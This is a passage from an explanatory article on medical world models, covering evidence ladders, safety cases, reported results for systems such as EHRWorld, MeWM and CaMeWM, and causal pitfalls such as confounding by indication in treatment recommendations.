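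Suppose the two hazards occur in 19 of every 1,000 decisions under usual care, 10 with the full adviser, and 11 with the rollouts switched off. The adviser prevents nine hazards per 1,000 decisions, but the rollouts account for only one of them. If a language model with the same data and tools also results in 11 hazards per 1,000 decisions, the hospital has little reason to prefer a world model. The ablation refutes the explanation that world models made the adviser safe, but the adviser could still be safe.

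Rollouts might also help by letting doctors see a forecast and notice when it looks wrong. To test this, researchers need a version of the system that plans with rollouts but doesn't display them.

Researchers can vary the data in the same way. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (2024) compared policies trained on different inputs, including the full set and a set without laboratory values. Clinicians gave no treatment about 25% of the time, more often than any of the AI policies. This difference appeared with every set of inputs, so no single set can explain it.

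Researchers also have to measure the results outside the system's own simulator, because a planner will naturally look good when it is tested against its own transition model. Fan and colleagues describe an early world model of sepsis used to train a treatment policy. Nobody could verify the policy inside that simulator, because the records contained no outcomes for treatments the patients hadn't received.

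### How much evidence does each claim need?

The rewritten claim is about advice, which makes it a level 4 claim. Developers of a less ambitious system may claim only that it forecasts well, and they need less evidence. Fan and colleagues set out a minimum for each capability level, summarised here in plainer words:

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting | The patient's state will develop as forecast under usual care | External validation on patients from a different period; calibration at each forecast horizon |
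| 2. Forecasting under a given action | If doctors take this action, the state will develop as forecast | Tests that forecasts respond to the action and move in the known direction; a documented list of actions |
| 3. Comparing alternative actions | One action would lead to a better outcome than another for this patient | An estimand fixed in advance; target-trial emulation; checks that similar patients received each option; sensitivity analyses; comparison with randomised trials |
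| 4. Planning or control | Following the system's plan improves outcomes safely | A safety case; prospective evaluation in stages; monitoring after deployment |

An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. Target-trial emulation means analysing past records as if they came from a trial designed beforehand.

The requirements accumulate, so a level 4 claim also needs everything listed for levels 1 to 3, because a planner's comparison of two doses can go wrong if the forecast for either dose is wrong. Suppose doctors in the training records gave the most noradrenaline to the sickest patients, whose blood pressure often fell anyway. A model could learn that high doses go with falling pressure and accurately forecast blood pressure under usual care. A planner using that model would withhold the drug from patients who need it.

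A level 2 test could catch this error by checking mechanism consistency: whether changing an action moves the forecast in the direction known to be correct. Good forecasting scores can't replace this check. Fan and colleagues cite a study in which the most accurate forecasting set-ups scored at or below chance on it in four of the five datasets where the researchers had specified the right direction.

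The earlier tests would still be useful after a successful trial. An average benefit across four hospitals can hide harm at one where the forecasts are poor. If a fifth hospital wants to use the adviser, its staff can check the calibration on their own patients long before anyone runs another trial.

Fan and colleagues consider the full list necessary but not sufficient for clinical use. Developers of a more capable system have more to prove, and its capability doesn't count as proof. SepsisAgent, for example, is a level 4 system in which a language model proposes treatments for sepsis and refines them using a learned world model. Its evidence consists of retrospective estimates from a single database. Delphi-2M, a level 1 forecaster, makes a more modest claim but has better support for it, because it has the external validation in Denmark described earlier.

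Saeed and colleagues published a similar ladder in April 2026, with different numbering. Their level 1 is a compact representation of the patient with no forecast, and their level 2 is forecasting without a chosen treatment. A level 2 system in their scheme therefore can't forecast the effect of a chosen treatment, whereas a level 2 system in Fan and colleagues' scheme takes an action as input. They divide level 3 into projecting the patient's course under one treatment (3a) and comparing several treatments (3b). Researchers can check a 3a forecast against patients who received that treatment, but they can't observe the outcomes of all the compared options in the same patient.

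The two ladders are strict about different claims. For planning, Saeed and colleagues require a prospective randomised study, and they knew of no system validated prospectively at that level. Fan and colleagues require staged prospective evaluation, which need not be randomised. For forecasts under one treatment, Saeed and colleagues require only accuracy among patients who received it. The model in the noradrenaline example might pass that test despite getting the direction of the drug's effect wrong. Fan and colleagues' test of direction is more likely to catch the error. For a vasopressor adviser, requiring both the test of direction and the randomised study would be prudent.

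### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its main claim here is the rewritten claim about the adviser. The sub-claims, each with its own evidence, should together establish the main claim.

Safety engineers use the word defeater for anything that weakens or invalidates such an argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, a possible defeater for the claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions.

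A sketch for the vasopressor adviser might look like this. The thresholds are again invented, and a real team would have to justify them with clinicians.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure forecasts are calibrated in all four hospitals | Forecasts made in real time but hidden from doctors | When the adviser forecasts a 20% chance of a pressure below 65, the true frequency is outside 15–25% in any hospital |
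| Forecasts respond correctly to the dose | Repeated rollouts for the same patient at different doses | A higher dose lowers the forecast pressure for more than 1% of patients |
| Suggested doses are better than usual ones | Target-trial emulation, compared with randomised trials | The estimated effect contradicts the trials |
| Doctors reject dangerous suggestions | Simulated cases with deliberate errors | Doctors accept more than one in ten of the errors |
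| The adviser is safe in use | A prospective study in the four hospitals | Hazards exceed 1% of decisions or are no rarer than in either comparison group, or 90-day deaths are higher |

The team has to write down the last column before the studies begin. Otherwise, it could redefine low pressure as below 50 mmHg after a bad result and report fewer hazards. Festor and colleagues, who found no agreed cut-off for low pressure, repeated their analysis across a range of thresholds. A team can do the same and still commit to one threshold for the main result.

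*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which show that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which remove the reason for believing it. A hazard rate of 3% in one hospital would rebut the claim about the adviser. If the monitors turned out to have recorded pressures at the wrong times, the calibration study would no longer support the claim, though the claim might still be true.

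The AI Clinician study contains a possible reason to doubt that a lower hazard count means safer treatment. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less severe organ failure. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated the low pressure because these patients were otherwise relatively well. An adviser that recommended treating all of them would reduce the hazard count, but some may not have needed the powerful drug they would receive. The team could ask independent doctors to review a sample of the flagged decisions and estimate how often leaving the pressure untreated was reasonable.

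Missing data can also weaken the argument. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* (2021) gives the example of fluid losses that nobody can record electronically. Software may then recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A study that relied only on the electronic record would miss this mistake, because the record would seem to justify the advice.

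Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers often document defeaters inconsistently, which can lead to overconfidence and lets developers game an audit. They propose a card for each defeater. For the unrecorded fluid, the card would include the adviser's version, the patients affected, the reasons for concern, the planned remedy, and the remaining risk. It would also list events that should reopen the question, such as a change in how nurses record fluids. The team would keep a record of the challenges it rejected and its reasons for rejecting them, so that a later reviewer could disagree.

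### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who build a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence that supports it and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming safety cases, accepts this as a natural concern. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but they typically arrive towards the end, when changing the system is expensive.

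The manifesto makes searching for defeaters a required and documented part of the work from the start. It also recommends writing a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false. For the vasopressor adviser, a separate team might argue that the system gives too much noradrenaline to patients who would have recovered without it. That team would look for complications of high doses, which the original team might have had no reason to count.

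A list of common defeaters can also help developers notice problems they didn't expect. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies in the argument.

These measures reduce the problem only if the people looking for defeaters are free to find serious ones. A developer can fill in dozens of cards about minor doubts and leave out the one that would stop the project. There is also little evidence so far on how well the newer methods work. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two case studies and left user studies for later. A hospital considering the adviser would do better to have people whose pay and reputation don't depend on the outcome write the countercase, and to give them the same data the developers have.

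## What have medical world models been shown to do?

Anyone writing a safety case for a medical world model would have few published studies to draw on. Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 for work from 2018 onward and screened 1,455 unique records. Only 14 studies met their strict definition, which required testing a learned model of how a patient or a medical scene changes. Models that predict a single future diagnosis did not count. More than half of the 14 were available as preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Most studies across the field were retrospective (using past records) or preclinical (stopping short of treating patients).

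The count is approximate. Software helped screen the records, and the researchers made the final decisions, but they did not have two people independently check every record. They did not register a protocol in advance or rate the studies' risk of bias on a common scale, and they do not present the result as a systematic review.

Fan and colleagues also searched by hand for newer work, which they keep separate from the 14. Their tables of recent systems have 36 entries. Eighteen concern individual patients' scans, records and treatments, and the other 18 are mostly about ultrasound, surgery and catheters. Only one of the patient systems reaches level 4, planning or control, compared with six of the others. Researchers have so far built planners for moving a probe or an instrument much more often than for choosing a treatment.

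### Forecasting a hospital stay

Mu and colleagues compared EHRWorld, the model that simulates hospital stays, directly with language models. They held back 579 stays for testing, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. EHRWorld simulated each stay from admission to discharge under the care that doctors had ordered, building on its own earlier answers even when those were wrong.

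Mu and colleagues gave the same task to 16 language models without training them on the records. The table shows the scores of the largest EHRWorld model, the language model it started from, and the two commercial models in the comparison. F1 runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B (before training) | EHRWorld-14B (after training) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical results within 10% of the true value | 39.3% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
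| Numerical results within 25% of the true value | 65.9% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Normal or abnormal status (F1) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Results in words, such as bacterial cultures (F1) | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

EHRWorld has the best score in every row, but its lead varies a lot. It leads GPT-5.2 by about four percentage points on numerical results and by 0.36 on results in words. Mu and colleagues' overall score, the average of the last three rows, is 0.765 for EHRWorld and 0.618 for GPT-5.2. About four-fifths of that gap comes from the results in words. EHRWorld was trained on one hospital's records, so it may have learned how that hospital's laboratory phrases its reports as well as how patients change. A language model without that training could not have learned the phrasing, and the scores can't separate the two kinds of learning.

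A tolerance of 25% is also generous. For the patient with a true blood pressure of 62 mmHg, any forecast from 47 to 77 would count as a success, although 47 would alarm a doctor and 77 would suggest that no drug is needed. Fewer than half of EHRWorld's numerical results pass with the stricter limit of 10%.

All the comparators were language models. A simple rule that repeats the patient's last measured value would also have been a useful comparator, because many laboratory values change little from one day to the next. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 71.6% reflects knowledge of how patients change.

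The better evidence for EHRWorld is that it lost less accuracy than GPT-5.2 as errors built up over a long simulation. When Mu and colleagues supplied the true history before every forecast, EHRWorld predicted 80.6% of numerical results to within 25% of the true value, and GPT-5.2 predicted 78.9%. When each model had to rely on its own earlier answers, the figures fell to 71.6% and 67.4%, widening the gap from 1.7 to 4.2 points. EHRWorld also handled sudden changes fairly well, predicting 69.7% of results to within 25% when they differed by more than half from the previous value.

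These results apply to a limited group of patients. All the records come from MIMIC-IV, a single-centre database. Mu and colleagues report removing stays in the top tenth for length or number of events, which would exclude many of the most complicated cases. It is unclear how strictly they applied this filter, since they also describe stays of more than 100 days in the finished dataset. The model was also given each patient's discharge diagnoses from the start, so its scores are probably higher than they would be on a ward.

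The test also provides little evidence about treatment decisions. EHRWorld forecast results under the care each patient received, and nobody checked what it would have predicted under different care. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess clinical usefulness and describe the system as a research tool.

### How well do language models simulate patients without extra training?

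The comparison is also relevant to the idea that capable language models already contain some model of the world. Without special training for the task, GPT-5.2 predicted two-thirds of numerical results to within 25% over whole hospital stays. It therefore has some ability to simulate a patient, though repeating the last value might account for part of its accuracy.

Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model predicted 64.7% of numerical results to within 25%, and its 30-billion-parameter model predicted 64.5%. EHRWorld's smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, reached 70.3%, more than either commercial model, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Language models trained on medical text did no better than general ones. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, reached 58.8%. Mu and colleagues conclude that training on medical text doesn't teach a model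 to follow a patient through time, and their figures support this for the models they tested. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models, so the size of EHRWorld's lead may be out of date.

Another group tested language models as implicit medical world models by giving them clinical notes and asking what would happen to the patient by particular times. Such questions test forecasting, not mechanism consistency. Fan and colleagues, who describe the study, suggest only that language models may contain partial knowledge of how patients change.

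The table's two columns for the 14-billion-parameter model give the fairest comparison in the EHRWorld study, because they show the same network before and after training. Since EHRWorld is itself a language model, the comparison shows only that training on patient records improves a language model's simulations.

### Forecasting disease over years

The peer-reviewed study of Delphi-2M appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Its external validation covered 1.9 million Danes, about 3,000 times the number of hospital stays in EHRWorld's test.

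The change of country matters because the British training data have a known bias. UK Biobank recruited volunteers, who tend to be healthier than the general population, so a model trained on them could easily underestimate disease elsewhere. Testing the model in a separate national population is a direct way to find out how much this bias affects its predictions.

The test supports the model's forecasts of disease rates. The model's simulated health histories are harder to check because each is only one of many possible futures. A large set of them could predict the right number of heart attacks in a town without identifying who will have one. A doctor could use the model to see who is at high risk of a heart attack, but not to estimate how much a particular drug would lower that risk, because UK Biobank contains little detail about treatment.

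A few models that do take treatments as input have also been tested beyond their original data. PatientWM, described in a preprint, predicts a patient's next state from the history of states and clinical actions. Its developers tested it on two versions of the MIMIC database and three external clinical datasets. HealthFormer models several kinds of physiological measurement together. Its developers went further by testing forecasts made under an intervention. They kept a trial of personalised nutrition out of the training data, used the model to predict how each participant's biomarkers would change over six months, and compared the forecasts with what followed. Fan and colleagues report that the model recovered the individual changes, but a change in a biomarker does not necessarily mean a change in health.

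### Choosing a treatment for liver cancer

The claim for MeWM is bolder than those for the forecasting models because MeWM recommends treatments. It covers transarterial chemoembolisation, in which doctors deliver chemotherapy drugs into the artery feeding a liver tumour and then block the artery. Doctors choose both the drugs and the blocking materials.

*Medical World Model*, the paper that introduced MeWM, describes a chain of models. GPT-4o proposes drugs and materials, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 narrows the list using clinical rules. A generative model then produces the CT scan expected after each combination. Another network outlines the tumour in the generated scan, and a survival model gives the patient a risk score. The planner builds up a treatment piece by piece and keeps the combination with the lowest score. Liu and colleagues point out that such a chain is easy to inspect,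 because people can check each intermediate result, but that an error in an early step passes to the later ones.

The researchers had 338 pairs of scans from before and after treatment, all from one centre, and kept a tenth of them, about 34 pairs, for testing. They also had 78 cases from a public collection at an American cancer centre. They used 80% of these to fine-tune and validate the model, which left about 16 for the final test. The model had not seen those patients before, but it had been fine-tuned on others from the same hospital, so this was not a test at a new site.

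In one experiment, three radiologists each sorted 24 real scans and 24 scans generated by MeWM into real and synthetic. They mistook five, seven and six of the generated scans for real ones, or a quarter on average. With the best of the four rival generators, they mistook two, four and three. MeWM's scans were therefore the most realistic in the comparison, but the radiologists still recognised most of them as synthetic. The experiment didn't test whether a generated scan matched what happened to that patient's tumour.

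The survival model matters more, because it determines which treatment ranks first. Its concordance index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients it ranks correctly by risk, was 0.752. The comparison model, a standard statistical method applied to measurements from the scans, scored 0.472, below the roughly 0.5 expected from chance, so it was easy to beat. A simple score based on tumour size and liver function could have been a stronger comparator.

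For treatment choice, the researchers measured how closely each recommendation matched the treatment on record. The table gives the F1 scores as percentages.

| Who or what chose the treatment | Single-centre patients | Public collection |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with the first scan | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| Physicians with MeWM | 61.5 | 80.0 |
| MeWM alone | 52.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model | 40.1 | 52.6 |

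Physicians agreed more often with the recorded treatments when they had MeWM's help, by 12.7 points in one group and 8.6 in the other. On its own, MeWM did slightly better than the physicians on the first centre's cases and clearly worse on the public collection. The two test sets had about 34 and 16 cases, so a handful of patients could change either result.

For one patient in the paper, the physician and MeWM together matched the recorded treatment more closely than either did alone. The recorded treatment consisted of two drugs, raltitrexed and lobaplatin, and two blocking materials, Lipiodol and gelatin sponge. The physician first chose all four plus a third drug, idarubicin, for an F1 of 89%. MeWM left out both idarubicin and the gelatin sponge, for an F1 of 86%. After seeing MeWM's suggestion, the physician dropped idarubicin and kept the sponge, matching the record exactly. This agreement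 doesn't show that the patient was better off without idarubicin, or that the recorded treatment was the best available.

MeWM also did better than every language model in the comparison, but the comparison was uneven because MeWM was trained on hundreds of the hospitals' own scans and treatment reports, while the language models were given only slices of the patient's first scan and a list of options. GPT-4o is also a component of MeWM. Adding the simulator, the survival model and the training data raised GPT-4o's score from 42.0 to 52.4 at the first centre, but nobody tested how much each contributed. The researchers did find that removing the network that outlines the tumour lowered MeWM's score by 3.3 points, while removing a training step that teaches the generator to tell treatments apart lowered it by only 1.4.

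### Other treatment simulators

CLARITY also compares treatments, but without generating a scan. Liu and colleagues explain that it takes the patient's clinical background and the time between scans, then uses a learned representation to simulate the course of the disease under a given treatment. A separate module turns that simulation into evidence for a decision. Fan and colleagues classify CLARITY as level 3. Its developers tested it on retrospective data, and no prospective evidence shows that it benefits patients.

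A planner that searches through treatments can recommend a combination that almost no one in its data received. CaMeWM, a newer system for the same liver treatment as MeWM, considers only treatments that doctors had given to clinically comparable patients. Its developers used records of 79 past treatment episodes, kept out of training, to estimate how well patients would survive under its choices. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves the system unable to recommend a treatment for a patient whose case is unlike any in the records.

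Some cancer models have worked on new groups of patients. Brain-WM predicts future brain scans and the next treatment for people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and its developers tested it partly on patients from other centres or studies. CoRe-WM uses breast scans to predict whether therapy will eliminate a tumour. It was trained on data from one breast cancer trial, I-SPY2, and its developers report that it also worked on patients from an earlier one, I-SPY1. Both systems forecast how the disease will progress under a given treatment, but neither compares alternative treatments for a patient.

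### Guiding probes and catheters

In medicine, world models have come closest to their original use in robotics when the action is a movement. When someone tilts an ultrasound probe, the image changes within a second, so the model's forecast can be checked quickly. Drug treatment is much harder to learn from because, as Liu and colleagues note, its effects may be delayed, some outcomes go unobserved, and doctors' habits influence who receives which drug.

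The most advanced test on people involved a system that guides the person holding the probe during an ultrasound of the carotid artery in the neck. To predict what a movement will show, the system looks up similar situations in stored recordings. It represents the images with features from V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the video encoder described above. It plans again after each movement. The system reached the target view in 86% of simulated runs on past recordings, then succeeded in 83% of attempts on volunteers whose scans were new to it.

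Such a small drop between recordings and living people is encouraging, but how much it means depends on the number of attempts, which Fan and colleagues don't give. If 25 of 30 attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 65% to 94%. With 250 successes in 300 attempts, it would be about 79% to 87%. The volunteers also differ from the patients who most need the scan, who may have narrowed arteries or be unable to lie still. A successful attempt means only that the correct view appeared on the screen, and a clinician would still have to find any disease in it.

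SonoGraph-WM controls a robot that moves an ultrasound probe, rather than advising a person. Its state is a scene graph, a map of the anatomical structures in view and how they relate. Its developers built the graph from CT scans. The model predicts how the graph will change as the probe moves, and the planner picks the next movement. In trials on a phantom, a physical stand-in for the body, the robot reached the target view 73.7% of the time. A phantom doesn't breathe or move away, so the success rate could well be lower on a person. The trials also provide little evidence about pressure on the skin, which is a safety concern when a machine holds the probe.

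Mistakes in catheter navigation have more serious consequences because they can injure the patient. Researchers have trained TD-MPC2, a general-purpose world model for control, to steer catheters through simulated vessels copied from different patients. One intended use is removing clots. In simulation, TD-MPC2 outperformed an agent that had learned to steer without a world model. This is close to the comparison needed to test whether rollouts help, although the two agents may differ in other ways. The researchers then tested the system in physical models of vessels under live X-ray imaging, but did not test it in living patients.

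Surgical robots have used world models to grasp objects, including objects that were new to them, in phantoms and in tissue outside the body. Systems without a learned world model have gone further. Fan and colleagues point out that a robot using conventional planning and tracking has already stitched together two tubes of tissue, a procedure called anastomosis, in living pigs. So far, the surgical evidence gives no reason to think that a robot needs a learned world model to operate well.

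### Has a world model changed a patient's care?

Fan and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient to establish clinical effectiveness. They tabulate evaluations for 46 systems or groups of related systems, including both earlier and recent examples. None of these evaluations reports outcomes for patients whom doctors treated on a world model's advice. Their database search ended in July 2026, though they added some studies by hand. A hospital could also be using such a system without having published anything about it.

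Several studies did measure the effect on doctors. Besides the MeWM experiment, Fan and colleagues describe a reader study of MedDream, a model trained on 2.65 million pairs of chest X-rays and text. With its help, trainee doctors agreed with a consensus of radiologists 63.0% of the time, up from 56.3%. Its developers describe MedDream in world-model terms, but it doesn't model how a patient changes over time. The result is evidence that an AI assistant can help trainees read X-rays, but the study didn't test whether simulating a patient's future helps anyone.

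The carotid study remains the clearest case of a world model guiding an action on a living person. However, the participants were volunteers, the outcome was a view on a screen, and nobody's diagnosis or treatment depended on it.

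## When does an accurate forecast fail to support a treatment choice?

Without outcomes from patients treated on a world model's advice, claims about treatment choice rest on past records. Doctors chose the treatments in those records, usually based on how ill the patient was. A model can accurately forecast the results of those choices and still recommend the wrong treatment.

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of them severely ill.

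| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| 100 mild | 2 of 20 die (10%) | 16 of 80 die (20%) |
| All 200 | 34 of 100 die (34%) | 26 of 100 die (26%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in each group. Yet in the bottom row, treated patients die at a higher rate than untreated patients, because doctors gave the treatment mostly to patients who were already likely to die. This is called confounding by indication, because the reason for treating a patient is also a reason to expect a bad outcome.

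A model with no information on severity would forecast a 34% risk of death for treated patients and 26% for untreated ones. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they would pass external validation at any hospital with similar patients and similar treatment habits. A planner that used them to minimise deaths would withhold the treatment from everyone. Seventy of the 200 patients would die, compared with 60 under the doctors' choices and 50 if everyone were treated. Using two million records with the same pattern would not correct the mistake.

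### From a rollout to a treatment effect

The remedy in this example is to calculate the death rate at each level of severity, then weight it by how common that level is among all the patients. If doctors treated everyone, the death rate would be half of 40% plus half of 10%, or 25%. If they treated no one, it would be 35%. Epidemiologists call this calculation the g-formula:

P(Y | do(a)) = Σₕ P(Y | a, h) × P(h)

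Here Y is the outcome, a is the treatment, and h is the patient's history before the decision, which in this case includes only severity. The notation do(a) means that somebody sets the treatment to a regardless of how ill the patient is. The misleading 34% comes from replacing P(h) with the mix of severities among treated patients, 80% of whom were severely ill.

Most intensive-care treatment involves a series of decisions. The probability of a recorded course of treatment is then a product of two kinds of terms, one for how the patient responds to each dose and one for how doctors choose the next dose. The g-formula removes the doctors' terms and inserts the doses of the plan under study. What remains is the product of transition terms that defines a rollout. Averaging many rollouts under a fixed plan is therefore a g-formula calculation, and the result is a treatment effect if the transition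 model is accurate and three conditions hold:

- **Consistency:** the treatment in the plan is the same as the one in the records. An input that records only "vasopressor: yes" covers many different doses, so it has no single effect for a model to learn.
- **Exchangeability:** among patients with the same recorded history, those who received the treatment would have fared the same on average as the others if both had received the same care. The condition fails if doctors acted on something that nobody recorded, such as mottled skin.
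- **Positivity:** every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors had treated all 100 severe patients, the records would contain no untreated ones, and the model would have to guess their death rate.

Researchers can partly check positivity by counting patients, but they can't verify exchangeability from the records because the records lack the necessary information.

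### Does a higher dose move the forecast the right way?

The mechanism consistency test described earlier can catch some of these errors, because the direction of certain drug effects is already known from pharmacology. In *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned the test into a score. They took a patient's history and drug doses, shifted the dose of one drug by ten percentile points (for instance, from the median to the 60th percentile), and ran the forecast again. The score is the share of forecasts that move in the known direction, excluding those that hardly move. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

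Zhang and colleagues assembled eight public datasets, half from medicine and half from engineered systems such as greenhouses. For five of the datasets, they listed 21 known directions of effect before training any model. The most accurate configurations beat chance at predicting these directions on only one of the five, district heating, where every design scored at least 0.88. Opening a valve there increases the flow, and the records show the same relationship. On the intensive-care data, the designs scored between 0.21 and 0.52. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is confounding by indication, since doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is low.

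They then added a training penalty for forecasts that moved in the opposite direction to the one declared. Consistency on the penalised effects rose above 0.99, while forecasting error hardly changed. A test of accuracy alone would therefore have shown little difference between the model that had these directions right and the one that had them wrong. The penalty did little for effects it didn't cover. Consistency stayed below chance for most of the drug effects left out of the penalty, and it fell for a few, including the effect of vasopressin on mean blood pressure. A convincing test should therefore include directions that the developers didn't train the model to follow.

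A model's errors about drug effects matter most when it moves to a hospital with different dosing habits. In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) simulated this move by training models on patients who had received little of a drug class and testing them on patients who had received a lot, and the reverse. When training and test patients came from the same mix, PatchTST, a widely used forecasting model, had an average error of 8.93 across nine vital signs, compared with 10.57 for repeating the last measurement. When vasopressor dosing differed between the two groups, PatchTST's error rose to 12.15, compared with 10.83 for repeating the last measurement.

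Xu and colleagues' own model, PhysioWorld, makes each forecast twice, once with the recorded drug doses and once with those doses set to zero. The difference is the model's estimate of the drugs' effects. The researchers supplied 70 rules about the direction in which 28 drugs move particular vital signs. If part of the estimate contradicts a rule, the program sets that part to zero. Across changes in patients and dosing, PhysioWorld's errors were 8–12% lower than those of the best outside competitor.

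The improvement came from the pharmacology in the rules. When Xu and colleagues reversed every rule, the model did worse than with no rules. They also tried to derive the direction of each drug's effect from the hospital records, but the results agreed with pharmacology for only 48% of drug and vital-sign pairs, about the rate expected from guessing.

However, a model can predict the right direction and still be unsafe to use for dosing. If it predicts a rise of 1 mmHg per dose step when the true rise is 5, it passes a test of direction, but a planner using it could give far too much of the drug. Pharmacology also doesn't establish in advance whether more noradrenaline would make a particular patient more likely to survive, which is what a doctor most wants to know. Clinicians can disagree even about the direction of simpler effects. *Physiology as Topology* (2026) had three outside clinicians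 judge 78 expected effects. For 17 of them, no majority agreed on both direction and timing, although nine of those disagreements were only about timing.

### Treatments outside the records

A planner can add most when it recommends treatments that doctors rarely use, but those treatments have the fewest records. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (Wang, 2026) modelled how 147,173 Americans responded to online advertisements for a heart drug, treating the advertisements each person saw in a week as the actions. Starting from week 4, and given the advertisements that people later saw, the model forecast 691 new prescriptions in the test group by week 52. The actual number was 711, an error of 2.9%. For visits to a relevant specialist, a more common outcome, forecasts made in the first half of the year were off by 4.5–7.5%. These overall errors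 don't measure how accurate the forecasts would be for advertisements that people rarely saw.

Wang then ran the model with all future advertising switched off, and the predicted share of people who would visit a specialist rose from 31% to 89%. A person's recorded exposure ended once they had made the visit, so the model had learned to treat an absence of advertisements as a sign of an imminent visit. Another type of model trained on the same data made a similar mistake, predicting 63%. Reading the rise to 89% as an effect of removing the advertisements would wrongly imply that they had been keeping people away from doctors.

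Milder tests would have missed the problem. Cutting the advertising to a quarter of its level left the forecast at 31%, and a placebo check changed it by less than 0.01 percentage points. Hospital records could mislead a model in the same way. Doctors stop a vasopressor when the patient recovers, so a model might learn that stopping the drug causes recovery.

Researchers can also create an impossible treatment by accident when they edit a model's inputs. *Intervention Granularity Matters* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, Duke University, 2026) examined 945,707 patient-hours of intensive-care records and found that many entries occur only as part of a larger bundle. For example, twenty dialysis-machine settings appeared only in hours with dialysis. The records also include a figure that combines the doses of all a patient's vasopressors into one equivalent dose. If a researcher raises the noradrenaline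 dose but leaves that figure unchanged, the model's inputs contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues then tested how much the choice of edit matters, using 1,019 occasions when doctors put a patient on a ventilator. They kept the patient's history fixed and changed either one ventilator setting or the whole set, copied from a real patient whose previous 24 hours had been similar. For patients with a documented oxygen setting, changing the whole set moved the predicted state by 4.9% on average, compared with 3.1% for the oxygen setting alone. The other four settings showed the same pattern. A researcher who edits one setting at a time could therefore conclude that the model barely responds to ventilation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a larger response isn't necessarily more correct.

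### Checking a comparison made from records

Researchers begin a target-trial emulation by describing the randomised trial that would answer the question. For noradrenaline, the protocol might include adults with septic shock from the moment their pressure first falls below 65 mmHg. It could compare starting the drug within an hour with waiting until the pressure falls below 55, and count deaths over the next 90 days. Researchers then apply this protocol to the records as closely as they can.

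Fixing the starting moment prevents a mistake that adjusting for severity can't repair. Suppose researchers instead compare patients who received the drug at any time in the first day with those who never did. A patient who dies in the second hour, before receiving the drug, counts as untreated. The drug then appears to save lives partly because patients have to live long enough to receive it. The protocol also has to describe a treatment that a hospital could deliver, as Wang and colleagues require for bundles.

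To check overlap, researchers estimate each patient's propensity, the probability of receiving each treatment. In the example of 200 patients, the probability of being treated is 80% for severe patients and 20% for mild ones, so both groups contain treated and untreated people. If doctors had treated 99% of the severe patients, the estimate for untreated severe patients would be based on one person.

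A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect. For example, noradrenaline given today can't change whether a patient was in hospital last year. If treated patients still have more past admissions after researchers adjust for severity, the adjustment has probably missed some difference in health. Finding no difference in past admissions is less informative, because the adjustment may have missed a difference in health that is unrelated to them.

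A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose frailty isn't in the records and raises the risk of death by 30 percentage points. To account for the whole 10-point benefit, frailty would have to be about 33 points more common among untreated patients than among treated patients of the same severity, for instance 50% compared with 17%. Doctors who know the unit can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

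CaMeWM, the liver-cancer system described earlier (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026), applies some of these ideas. It estimates propensities from the patient's scan and eight clinical measurements, all taken before treatment. It counts an option as a treatment that comparable patients received only if its propensity is at least 5%. For each permitted treatment, the system generates eight possible follow-up scans and estimates survival from each. It then picks the treatment with the highest average estimated survival after subtracting an allowance for variation among the eight estimates.

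Gao and colleagues judged these choices with a doubly robust estimate rather than the generated scans. This estimate combines the propensities with a separate forecast of survival based on real patients. Given enough data, it should be close to the truth if at least one of those two parts is correct and the other assumptions hold. The estimated gain was 9.6 weeks of life over the first three years, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 18.1 weeks.

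That interval only just excludes zero, and the 79 treatment episodes included only two treatments. These data were also a weak test of the 5% rule, because with two options at least one always has a propensity of 50% or more, so the rule could never exclude both. The propensities came from a neural network trained on at most about 63 episodes at a time, so an estimate near 5% could easily be wrong.

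Hidden confounding is also possible. If doctors avoided one treatment for patients who looked too weak for it, and nobody recorded that impression, the estimated gain could be false even if the scans are realistic. Gao and colleagues say their method doesn't remove this kind of bias. They also report that CaMeWM chose the recorded treatment in 51% of cases, but they don't count agreement as proof that the choice was correct. The same caution applies to MeWM's agreement scores.

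### How many patients would a switch harm?

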